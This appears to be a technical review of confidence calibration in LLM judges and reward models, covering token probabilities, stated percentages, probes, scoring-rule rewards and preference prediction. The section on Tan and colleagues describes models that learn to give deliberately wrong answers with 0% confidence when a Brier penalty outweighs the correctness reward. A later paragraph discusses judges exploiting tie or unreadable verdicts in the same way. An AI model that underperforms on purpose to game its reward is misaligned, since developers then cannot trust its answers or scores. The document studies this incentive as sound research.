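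The formula also gives a negative score to a judge that reports 5% confidence and is right on 5% of those verdicts, because its accuracy is below 50%, even though it is perfectly calibrated. The two numbers that go into the score are more informative than the score itself. A developer who knows that GPT-4.1 is very confident on 38% of pairs and right on 83% of those can decide whether that is good enough.

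### Token probabilities as grades

Token probabilities can make grades finer as well as flag doubtful verdicts. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how G-Eval, a grading method from 2023, does this. Judges that rate text on a scale from 1 to 5 repeatedly give the same few ratings, which leaves many ties. G-Eval therefore multiplies each possible rating by its token probability and adds up the results. For example, a judge might give one text a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, and another text a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. Both texts would otherwise get a 4, but their expected ratings are 3.6 and 4.4.

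The expected rating averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so it doesn't show how uncertain the judge was. A judge that is certain of a 3 and a judge split evenly between a 1 and a 5 both give an expected rating of 3.

AlpacaEval 2 is a public ranking of chat models by their win rate against a fixed baseline. It calculates the win rate by averaging the probabilities that the judge assigns to the model's answers, rather than counting each verdict as a win or a loss. A model that the judge favours with a probability of 0.6 in every comparison therefore gets a win rate of 60% instead of 100%. This also means that miscalibrated probabilities make the win rate miscalibrated.

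The format of the task affects how much probability a judge gives its verdict. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six general-purpose judges on 80 test questions. The average probability of the chosen verdict was 65% when judges rated one answer from 0 to 9, and 80% when they compared two answers and could also call a tie. Xie and colleagues suggest that judges are less certain without a second answer to compare. But a ten-step scale also splits probability between neighbouring ratings, such as 6 and 7, which lowers the probability of the chosen rating without indicating much uncertainty about quality.

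The older Llama-2-70B was by far the most confident judge of answers from its smaller relative, Llama-2-7B, with an average confidence of 95%, and it also gave the highest ratings. Xie and colleagues think that judges may be biased towards models from their own family. These figures don't establish this, because Llama-2-70B may be just as confident about other models' answers. The study's main results also concern how confident the judges were, and a highly confident judge isn't necessarily overconfident. GPT-4o had the lowest average confidence of the six judges in both formats, below that of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

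### When token probabilities stop working

Qi and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdicts in JSON, between 99.4% and 100% of the token probabilities were above 0.999. The model judged whether a source supported a claim in news summaries (SummEval), statements checked against Wikipedia (FEVER) and scientific claims (SciFact). When nearly every probability is close to 1, an expected rating is almost the same as the single most likely rating.

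On these datasets, the probabilities mostly didn't separate correct judgments from errors. The AUROC was about chance on FEVER (0.52) and SciFact (0.51), and it was 0.37 on SummEval, where wrong judgments tended to get higher probabilities than correct ones. Recalibration could have usefully spread out the saturated probabilities, since even 0.9991 and 0.99999 are 4.5 apart in log-odds, but only if the lower ones had contained more errors.

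For the three Qwen3.5 judges, the AUROC was 0.33 to 0.42 on SummEval and 0.42 to 0.49 on FEVER. Qi and colleagues don't explain why the judges tended to give higher probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their correct ones. The judges may be more certain when they approve a summary than when they reject it, and most of their errors may be wrong approvals. If so, checking approvals and rejections separately might reveal some useful information in the probabilities.

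Token probabilities did much better on Qi and colleagues' own data from the job site Indeed, where GPT-4.1-mini checked AI-written text about job applicants against criteria such as accuracy and grammar. The AUROC was 0.84 for judging whether the skills mentioned were relevant. It was higher on three other criteria, but those figures are less reliable. On one, the judge was right 98.7% of the time, so the AUROC of 0.91 rests on about six errors. Token probabilities need testing on each task, since the same model's probabilities were worthless on another task.

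### Checking the reasoning behind a verdict

Qi and colleagues propose estimating confidence from the judge's written reasoning instead. Their method, VERDI, has the judge list the claims in a text, check each one against the source and then give a verdict, all in one response. A separate program computes three measures from that response:

- **Alignment** is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that support its final verdict.
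- **Claim margin** is the share of individual claims that fall on the majority side, so it is 1 if the judge accepts or rejects all of them.
- **Grounding** is the share of quoted text that really appears in the source.

A logistic regression combines these with simpler features, such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words. It needs labelled verdicts for training, but no further runs of the judge.

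For GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI reached an AUROC of 0.72 on SummEval, 0.74 on FEVER and 0.91 on SciFact. Its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.56 to 0.70 for the Qwen3.5 judges. On a sample of 500 FEVER claims, VERDI scored 0.74, compared with 0.58 for a method that runs the judge five times and measures agreement. The gap was much smaller on SummEval, where VERDI scored 0.67 and the other method 0.65.

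Much of VERDI's success may come from how long and how hesitant the reasoning is, rather than from checking whether the reasoning supports the verdict. On FEVER, the AUROC was 0.53 with alignment as the only feature, barely above chance, and 0.69 with only the simpler features. On SummEval, the simpler features alone reached 0.63, against 0.64 for the full set, and on Indeed's own data they did slightly better than the full set.

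Alignment can also understate how confident a judge should be. In one example, a judge checks three claims about a job applicant, finds two accurate and one fabricated, and rejects the text. The judge has no reason for doubt, because its instructions say to reject a text if any claim is fabricated. Yet Qi and colleagues give this verdict an alignment of 0.67 and describe the resulting confidence as moderate. By their own definition it should be only 0.33, because only the fabricated claim supports a rejection. The judge needs the least help when every claim supports the same verdict, and those are the cases where the measure works best.

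In 59% of the errors on FEVER, alignment was at least 0.8, so the judge had argued consistently for a wrong verdict and its reasoning gave no sign of the error. A regression trained on Indeed's data also transferred poorly to a new task, with an AUROC of 0.52 on SummEval, although one trained on FEVER transferred better. VERDI is designed for checking claims against a source and doesn't apply to pairwise comparisons like those in JudgeBench.

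### Telling the judge that it is overconfident

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so the only practical ways to measure their confidence now are to ask for a percentage or to sample repeatedly. Anthropic has never offered token probabilities for its Claude models, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 provides them only when its reasoning is turned off.

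Hsiao argues that stated confidence has also become the better measure on newer commercial models. The study covers 18 models and tests the calibration of ten of them on AggreFact, a collection of tasks in which the judge decides whether a source supports a statement. The test used 300 examples from each of nine tasks. The basic prompt explained what each range of percentages should mean. Hsiao then added a warning that the judge had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations", especially when it answered "False". A second addition had the judge argue for "True", then for "False", before deciding.

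The additions lowered the calibration error of all ten models. The table shows six of them, along with the change in balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported statements and its accuracy on unsupported ones.

| Judge | Calibration error, basic prompt | With both additions | Change in balanced accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 |
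| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

Sonnet 4.5 improved the most among the newer models. Hsiao's calibration plot shows that it fell from 8.9% to 3.8%, which differs slightly from the table. With the new prompt, the five older models lost an average of 1.8 points of balanced accuracy, while the five newer ones gained 0.7. Hsiao calls the groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the older group includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in June 2025.

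Newer models, unlike older ones, follow the longer prompt without losing accuracy, but they are no better at stating a correct percentage. With the basic prompt, the average calibration error was about 11% in both groups. With the additions, it fell to 6.7% for the older models and 7.9% for the newer ones.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. Alone, it reduced the average error by 4.5 points in the older models and 3.6 in the newer ones, while the debate alone hardly changed the error. This makes the result a little less impressive, because the warning is the same for every example and may mostly lower all the percentages, which a developer with labelled examples could also do by recalibration. The warning might also make a judge that was already well calibrated underconfident.

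Hsiao also counts the judges' wider use of the percentage scale as an improvement. A wider spread can help separate good verdicts from bad ones only if the judges give lower percentages to the verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. A judge that is right on nearly every easy case should report high confidence on nearly all of them. An AUROC for errors would show whether the extra spread is informative, but the study's main measures don't include one.

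Hsiao could run the direct comparison with token probabilities only on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so it is narrower than the overall claim. The token-based method was G-Eval's expected ratings, and the data came from SummEval, where experts rated summaries for consistency, coherence and relevance. On the two GPT-5 models, ranking summaries by stated confidence worked better than ranking them by G-Eval's ratings on the criteria where experts disagreed most. G-Eval did better on the two older models.

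This tests whether a score ranks summaries as experts do, not how often a verdict is right at a given confidence. The two methods also used different prompts. G-Eval's judge gave a rating from 1 to 5, while the other judge answered "True" or "False" with a percentage and, in Hsiao's full version, argued both sides first. Some of the advantage could come from that extra reasoning. The newer models also had to have reasoning turned off to obtain token probabilities, and this may make them worse judges.

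Radharapu and colleagues' results give Hsiao's conclusion some independent support. They tested how well different confidence measures separated right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench, using open models that write out their reasoning. For all seven judges, the stated percentage had a higher AUROC than the maximum token probability. The difference was negligible for the smallest Llama model but large for Qwen 32B (0.69 against 0.51). Because the judges were open models and their verdicts were checked against correct answers, the results suggest that the advantage of stated confidence isn't limited to recent GPT models or to matching expert ratings.

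### What hidden states add

If a model's internal activations contain better information about its errors than its words do, a probe should be able to find it. On JudgeBench, the probes that Radharapu and colleagues trained were much better calibrated than the confidence percentages that models stated, but hardly any better at identifying errors.

| Judge | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
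|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

The J1 models are versions trained specifically as judges. For the plain 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe nearly halved the ECE while the AUROC stayed the same, as one would expect from recalibration. The probe learned from thousands of labelled verdicts how often the judge is right, while the stated percentages were not corrected. Applying Platt scaling to the percentages with the same labels would have been a fairer comparison and might have removed much of the difference.

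Another reason for the similar AUROCs is that the probe could partly detect the judge's own estimate. Radharapu and colleagues deliberately had each judge express its uncertainty before giving a verdict and took the activations after that, so that the probe could use hedging in the text as well as other internal information. The small gains therefore give little reason to think that the activations contain information about which verdicts are wrong beyond what the judges express. A more complex probe might still find something that a linear one misses.

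The probes didn't transfer equally well to every test. They were too cautious on RewardBench, where judges are usually right. The ECE for Qwen 32B was 0.106 with the probe and 0.027 with stated percentages. The smallest J1 model had an ECE of 0.190 with the probe, although its stated percentages were almost perfectly calibrated there. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable in areas such as medicine, where a confident error is harmful. That depends on what happens to the doubtful cases, because sending many correct verdicts to human reviewers takes up their time.

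### Confidence in a model's own answers

Newer models can be fairly well calibrated about their own answers, which makes their overconfidence as judges seem more fixable. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation and the wording of well-known books. A fourth group covered facts that were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times.

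| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

A respondent that is right on 76% of questions and always reports 76% confidence has a Brier score of 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, so its percentages must separate its right answers from its wrong ones quite well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored 0.247 by always reporting its average accuracy, and it did much worse than that. It was one of the most recent models in the study, so newer models aren't always better calibrated. Within the Claude family, however, each new version of Opus and Sonnet had a lower Brier score than the last.

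Good discrimination was easier because a quarter of the questions were unknowable by design. A model can lower its Brier score simply by recognising these questions and reporting 25% confidence. The strongest models often did so, but were underconfident on them because they guessed correctly more than a quarter of the time. Judges rarely get such an obvious signal that they should be unsure. In JudgeBench, for example, both answers look plausible and the error is subtle.

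A model that is perfectly calibrated about its own answers still has to adjust its confidence when it judges between two responses. Suppose it thinks its own answer to a four-option question has a 60% chance of being correct, and gives one of the other options 10%. If it then judges two responses that give those two answers, and exactly one is correct, its confidence in the first should be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If it repeated its original 60%, it would be underconfident as a judge.

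The error can also go the other way. A judge reads an argument for each answer before it decides, and a fluent but mistaken solution may persuade it to give up its own correct answer and be very sure of the wrong one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not test this, because they gave their models only short answer options, with no arguments for the wrong ones.

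## Judges trained to report probabilities

Developers can also train a judge to give better probabilities, usually with reinforcement learning. The judge writes a verdict and a confidence, and what it learns about confidence depends on the reward formula.

### Which report earns the most

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and each training example records one annotator's choice. The judge reports q, the probability that the annotator chose A.

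The simplest reward for training a judge is 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. This reward doesn't depend on the judge's stated confidence. If the label is A 70% of the time, a judge that picks A earns 0.7 on average whether it reports a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

An obvious fix is to pay the judge the probability it placed on the recorded label. This makes things worse. The expected reward is

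0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which keeps rising until q = 1. For any pair with a true rate above one half, the best report is 1, and for any pair below it the best report is 0.

The Brier score solves the problem by penalising the squared error. If p is the true rate, the expected reward and its derivative are

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q)

The derivative is zero only at q = p, so the best report is 0.7. The logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label has the same optimum.

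| Reward | Report 0.50 | Report 0.70 | Report 0.90 | Report 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the right verdict (A) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probability on the recorded label | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Brier | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Logarithm | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 | minus infinity |

A judge also loses reward if its report varies at random. If the correct probability is 0.7 and the judge reports 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average report is correct, but its expected Brier reward is 0.75 instead of 0.79. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging with Confidence* that this loss equals the variance of the report. The best judge under this reward therefore gives the same number every time it sees the same pair.

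### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A proper scoring rule can backfire when a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared reward schemes for models that answer a question and state how likely they are to be right. They trained three small models, of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics and on questions about supplied documents.

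If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence. The usual remedy is to add a reward of 1 for a correct answer, but the balance between the two parts matters. With a Brier penalty of weight k, a model that has probability p of being right and says so honestly earns

p − kp(1 − p)

on average. For k = 1 this is p², so the model always gains by improving its answer. For k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong.

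The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model did roughly this. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions about documents, after Tan and colleagues removed some of the documents.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
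| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, the model's accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. It fell almost to zero on one of the mathematics datasets but hardly changed on another, so the incentive doesn't always have much effect.

Correctness-only training produced the most overconfident models. With k = 1, the Qwen 2.5 model was well calibrated on mathematics. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that are highest on average when a model reports the true probability, but that penalise overstating and understating it unequally. Under the most cautious of these, a model that is right 70% of the time loses an average of 0.13 by reporting 90% instead of 70%, but only 0.05 by reporting 50%. Under the Brier score, it loses 0.04 either way. Models were mostly more overconfident on average when the reward penalised overconfidence less. The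 exception was one model on mathematics, where many of its answers had an invalid format. The most cautious reward also lowered the Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy by 20 points on easy questions in one mathematics dataset, even though in theory it gives no reason to answer wrongly.

These experiments studied question answering, and only some of the results should carry over to judging. The argument about correctness-only rewards applies directly, because a reward that ignores confidence can't correct a judge that starts out overconfident. There is also a little evidence from judges themselves. In Radharapu and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, the J1 judges, which were trained with reinforcement learning, had slightly higher calibration error in their stated percentages than ordinary models of the same size. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that learning to judge fixes overconfidence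 by itself.

Deliberate mistakes should be less of a problem when a judge must choose between two answers, because it can be certain its choice is wrong only if it knows which answer is right. Under the Brier score alone, picking A with 70% confidence and picking B with 30% confidence earn the same reward and convey the same information. The problem returns if the judge can call a tie or write an unreadable verdict and these are scored as ordinary wrong answers, because the judge can then be sure of being wrong without knowing which answer is better. Having the judge report only the probability that B is better avoids this, since the verdict then follows from that number.

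### Predicting how a population would vote

Li and colleagues trained judges to report the distribution of preferences in a population. For two answers, this is a single probability, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers B. They used two older open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and compared two ways to allocate 50,000 labels.

The first method was supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. If seven of the ten labels favour B, the judge learns to write "0.7". This needs several labels per pair, because with one label the target would always be 0 or 1. The second method was reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each, using a Brier or logarithmic reward. Single labels can be enough here because, over many similar pairs, the judge gets the highest average reward by reporting how often B wins. A judge that memorised the labels could get an even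 higher reward by reporting 0 or 1, but the judge saw each pair only once during reinforcement learning.

The labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues instructed to judge as one of seven characters, such as a technical specialist, a safety advocate or an everyday user. The everyday user had four times the weight of each of the others. Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 new pairs with ten such labels each. The table gives each judge's root-mean-square error in percentage points, measured against the share of votes, and how often its verdict matched the majority.

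| Judge | Error, Gemma | Error, Qwen | Majority match, Gemma | Majority match, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated percentage | 35 | 43 | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Untrained, token probability with temperature scaling | 29 | 34 | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Supervised, ten labels per pair | 31 | 34 | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier | 28 | 30 | 87.1% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithm | 31 | 35 | 85.5% | 82.4% |

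The Brier reward gave the best results on both measures, but the trained judges were still typically off by about 30 points. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the true rate, so even a perfect judge would show an error of up to 16 points. For Gemma, temperature scaling came within two points of reinforcement learning without changing the judge's weights. Training most clearly improved the judges' verdicts.

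Li and colleagues conclude that single labels on many pairs are a better use of a fixed budget than many labels on a few. Their main comparison changes the training method as well as the allocation of labels, but a further test supports the conclusion. When they applied the Brier reward to the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, the Qwen judge improved on the untrained model but did worse than the one trained on 50,000 pairs. Another disadvantage of supervised training is that it treats the digits as text. If the target is "0.7", it doesn't necessarily penalise "0.1" more than "0.6", whereas the Brier score does.

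The reported ECE also fell, from 0.118 to 0.088 for Gemma and from 0.185 to 0.102 for Qwen. Temperature scaling did slightly better for Gemma, at 0.083, and worse for Qwen, at 0.153. But error against the vote share is a better test of this training than ECE, because Li and colleagues reduced each set of ten votes to its majority before computing ECE. A judge that reports 70% on 100 pairs, each with a 70/30 split, matches the population exactly. Yet the majority agrees with it on all 100 pairs, so its ECE is 0.30.

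Position bias fell sharply after training. When a consistent judge sees a pair of answers in both orders, its two probabilities that the answer shown second is better should add up to 1. For Qwen, the average departure from 1 fell from 0.35 to 0.10, and the share of pairs on which it chose the same answer in both orders rose from 50% to 90%. For Gemma, that share rose from 73% to 89%. The training data contained a swapped copy of every pair with the label reversed, so some of the improvement probably came from those copies rather than from the scoring rule.

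The tests against human judgements were more limited. On PandaLM, a set of 1,000 pairs each labelled by three experts, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the majority on 73.2%, compared with 66.5% for the original GPT-4, which is now a weak baseline. In another test, the trained Qwen judges predicted how often users of Chatbot Arena would prefer one version of Google's Gemma to another. The closest prediction was 36.6%, and the true figure was 43.4%. That is a reasonable estimate of an overall win rate, but neither test shows whether the judges can predict how people would split on a particular pair.

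Li and colleagues also report that the training preserved accuracy on questions with correct answers. The two judges trained with the Brier reward scored 46.6% and 44.9% on JudgeBench, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the comparison leaves out the untrained Gemma and Qwen models, so it can't show whether training raised or lowered their accuracy. (JudgeBench's official method runs each pair in both orders, and GPT-4o gets 50.9% under it. Tian and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o was 49.7%, which makes it more likely that they also required consistent verdicts.)

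### Percentages that bunch together

A judge trained with a proper scoring rule may still use only a few round numbers when it writes its confidence as text. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found this in models trained to solve mathematics and coding problems. Even with methods that rewarded calibration, the effective number of different confidence values, which gives less weight to rare ones, stayed in single digits. Right and wrong answers therefore often had the same confidence, which lowers the AUROC.

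Fan and colleagues set aside two tokens in the model's vocabulary and use the relative probability of the first as the confidence. The model computes this number directly instead of sampling it as text, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce its squared error. The resulting confidences covered the full range from 0 to 1, and Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than with methods that write out a percentage.

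The same approach might suit an LLM judge, which already has a natural pair of tokens, "A" and "B". Token probabilities performed badly in several of the judge tests described earlier, but nobody had trained those probabilities to predict errors. Fan and colleagues did not test judges, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over.

### A judge that gives ratings as well as a verdict

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe an unusually detailed reward for a judge. They work at Gnani.AI, which builds language models for English and eight Indian languages. Their judge, based on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, reasons about two responses, rates the helpfulness of each and then has to rank one above the other. The reward has four main parts:

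| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct ranking | +4 |
| Distance of the ranking and the two ratings from the labels | a penalty that grows with the distance |
| Ranking that contradicts the judge's own ratings | −0.5 |
| Unreadable verdict | −8 |

Raj and colleagues limit the total reward for readable verdicts to between −6 and 4, before a small adjustment that keeps the judge from overusing some ranks. An unreadable verdict scores −8, which is worse than any readable one, so the judge can't gain by answering a hard pair with nonsense. The training set includes each pair in both orders, so the judge can't do well by favouring one position.

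The distance penalty matters because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several outputs for the same pair. In 78% of cases, all the outputs ranked the same response first. A reward for the correct ranking would then be equal for all of them and teach the judge nothing, but the penalty could still differ because it depends on their ratings. This probably explains why calibration kept improving after accuracy had stopped improving. Raj and colleagues kept the version from step 100 because later versions were worse on both accuracy and calibration. Many developers rescale the rewards within each group of outputs, but Raj and colleagues didn't, because rescaling can make a trivial difference in ratings count as much as a wrong verdict.

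"Calibration" here means closeness to the labelled ratings. The judge doesn't report a probability of being right, and training with the penalty would not teach it to. The penalty uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Suppose that, among pairs the judge can't tell apart, the label is +3 (much better) seven times in ten and −3 (much worse) the other three. The average label is 1.2, but the ranking penalty on its own is lowest at about 2.4, much closer to the majority label of +3. Training with the Brier score would lead the judge to report the 70/30 split.

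The judge was right on 90.8% of comparisons in RM-Bench, against 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Most of the advantage came from the hard pairs, where one response has the better style and the other the better substance. This is good evidence of accuracy, but Google's Gemini Flash produced the preference labels for the Indian languages, and Raj and colleagues have not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak those languages. They also trained a language model against this judge.

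### Reward models that output a range of grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces a reward model's single score with a probability for each grade from 1 to 9, taken from the model's token probabilities for those digits. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a grade drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. This separates how much better a response is on average from how likely it is to be better. For example, if A gets an 8 or a 5 with equal probability and B always gets a 6, A has the higher average grade (6.5) but only a 50% chance of winning.

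Training still maximises the log probability given to the recorded winner. On a single pair, this pushes the winner's score towards 9 and the loser's towards 1, so the model can become overconfident by memorising labels, as an ordinary reward model can. A second version adds labels rating each response good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put its probability on scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. Soft targets for ordinary reward models also use extra information about quality.

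The expected calibration error on RewardBench fell from 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 10.6% with the new method and 5.2% with the quality labels. But the test compares the model's confidence with labels, verified by GPT-4o and people, that rate each response as good, normal or bad. It therefore measures confidence in the rating of a single response, not confidence that one response is better than another.

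| Model | ECE for quality level | Accuracy on quality level | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 69.6% | not reported |
| Trained on preferences | 10.6% | 81.0% | 91.3% |
| Trained on preferences and quality levels | 5.2% | 90.9% | 88.9% |

The model with the lowest ECE was slightly worse at choosing between two responses. It also had an advantage over the other two because it had learned from the same three-level scale that the test uses. The lower errors needn't mean that the models became more cautious. If all three were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 96%, 92% and 96%, and the fall in ECE came mostly from higher accuracy.

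### Matching people's preferences without judging quality

Judges trained on preference distributions can reproduce the population's mistakes, because a proper scoring rule trains them to report how often each label occurs, whatever the labels measure. If 70% of readers prefer an answer because they haven't noticed a wrong date, the judge still scores best by reporting 0.70.

The objection applies especially to Li and colleagues' data. If only the technical specialist among the seven characters notices a factual error, the judge learns to give the wrong answer a probability of 0.9, because the specialist casts one vote in ten on average. If none of the characters notices the error, the probability is 1. More votes won't help, because they all come from the same model and are likely to miss the same errors.

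Li and colleagues treat questions with a correct answer as a special case in which the whole population agrees. That works for simple arithmetic, but people often disagree about hard questions with a definite answer, and sometimes most of them are wrong. The errors that judges must catch in JudgeBench are subtle, so there is little reason to expect a judge that predicts popular opinion to do well on it.

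For tone, length or style, there may be no correct answer beyond what people prefer. In that case, a judge that reports a 50/50 split gives a developer more useful information than one that always names a winner. But a report of 0.5 is ambiguous. Although Li and colleagues intend it to show disagreement between people, a judge with no information about a pair would also score best by reporting something close to 0.5. To distinguish the two cases, the judge would need to report a second number for the uncertainty of its estimate. The reward model from Hong, Tang and Wang does something similar by outputting a distribution over the preference rate.

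The Brier reward works equally well with labels from verified answers, where it leads a judge to report the probability that its verdict is correct. A developer interested in both preference and correctness could collect both kinds of label and train the judge to report a probability for each. For the answer with the wrong date, the judge might report a 0.70 probability that people prefer it and a 0.05 probability that it is correct.

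## Whether a wider margin means a better answer

If a grader prefers answer A to answer B by a margin of 3, and answer C to answer D by a margin of 1, the difference in quality between A and B is not necessarily the larger one. Comparisons mainly show how consistently people choose one answer over another, and that depends on more than the size of the difference. Developers assume that a wider margin means a larger difference whenever they average scores or treat a point of reward as a unit of quality.

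### Why comparisons don't measure amounts

Suppose every reader privately rates both answers out of 10 and chooses the one with the higher rating. Readers differ, so the gap between the two ratings has an average and a spread (its standard deviation across readers). If the gaps follow a normal distribution, then

share preferring A = Φ(average gap / spread)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The share depends only on the ratio, so a small gap can produce near-unanimity if readers hardly differ about it. The figures below are invented.

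| Pair | Average gap | Spread | Share preferring A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, but B has one spelling error | 0.1 | 0.05 | 98% | 3.8 |
| Short answer (A) and long tutorial (B) | 1 | 4 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Trade-off with no winner on average | 0 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| Two equally good paraphrases | 0 | 0.05 | 50% | 0 |

The two texts that differ only by a spelling error have the widest margin, although the average gap between the short answer and the tutorial is ten times as large. Each reader has nearly the same opinion of the text with and without the error, so their tastes cancel out and leave only the effect of the error. A margin of 0 is just as ambiguous. Both the trade-off and the paraphrases have one, but a typical reader sees a difference of about three points between the two sides of the trade-off and almost none between the paraphrases.

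Most readers can even prefer the answer with the lower average rating. If 55 readers in 100 rate A one point higher than B and the other 45 rate B five points higher than A, A wins the vote, but B's average rating is 1.7 points higher, which can't be worked out from the readers' choices alone.

The noise model that Khorasani and colleagues use would allow a weaker inference, limited to margins on the same prompt. Those margins share one noise scale in the model, so a wider margin still means a larger gap in quality. This can fail because two near-copies that differ only by a spelling error produce much less noise than two very different answers to the same question.

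Strength ratings could in principle separate the quality gap between two responses from the noise, but real datasets rarely contain the comparisons this requires. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a prompt's noise scale can be recovered only if its strength ratings can't be explained by giving each response a single number. In HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, 12 of 22,756 prompts met this condition, and in the older HelpSteer2, none of 6,765 did.

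### Confidence and agreement between people

Confidence seems to correlate with how often people agree. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) simulates a tutoring service in which OpenAI's gpt-6-luna plays students described in short profiles. For each question, the model chooses between answers from two tutors with different styles.

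The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and, for each order, with the labels A and B assigned both ways. It responds to each of these four prompts four times, giving 16 votes. To get a probability, Puech and colleagues add half a vote to each answer's count for each prompt, convert the counts to log-odds and average them across the prompts. If all 16 votes favour one answer, its probability is 4.5 / 5 = 0.9, the highest possible value.

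Two of the researchers then labelled 204 comparisons, choosing the answer that the described student would rather receive. They couldn't see the judge's verdict or each other's choices. The published percentages make it possible to work out how often they both chose the judge's favourite, split, or both rejected it:

| Judge's probability | Pairs | Researchers agreed | Both chose its favourite | Split | Both rejected it |
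|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 38 | 55% | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 78 | 63% | 37 | 29 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 82% | 67 | 16 | 5 |

If two people each independently picked the judge's preferred answer with the probability p that the judge gave it, they would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This formula gives 52%, 68% and 82% for the three groups, close to the actual rates of 55%, 63% and 82%. The groups are small, so the difference between 55% and 63% could be due to chance, but the difference between 55% and 82% is about three standard errors.

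The last column shows a different kind of uncertainty. Under the same assumption, both researchers would reject the judge's favourite on about three pairs in the middle group and one in the top group, but they rejected it on 12 and five. On some of these pairs, people probably agree with each other and the judge is wrong. This fits with the judge's overconfidence in the middle group, where it gave its favourite an average probability of 0.80 but the researchers chose that answer 66% of the time.

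Puech and colleagues note that the labels came from two researchers rather than from students who fit the profiles, and that one of the two had written those profiles. The two researchers also marked only which answer was better, not by how much.

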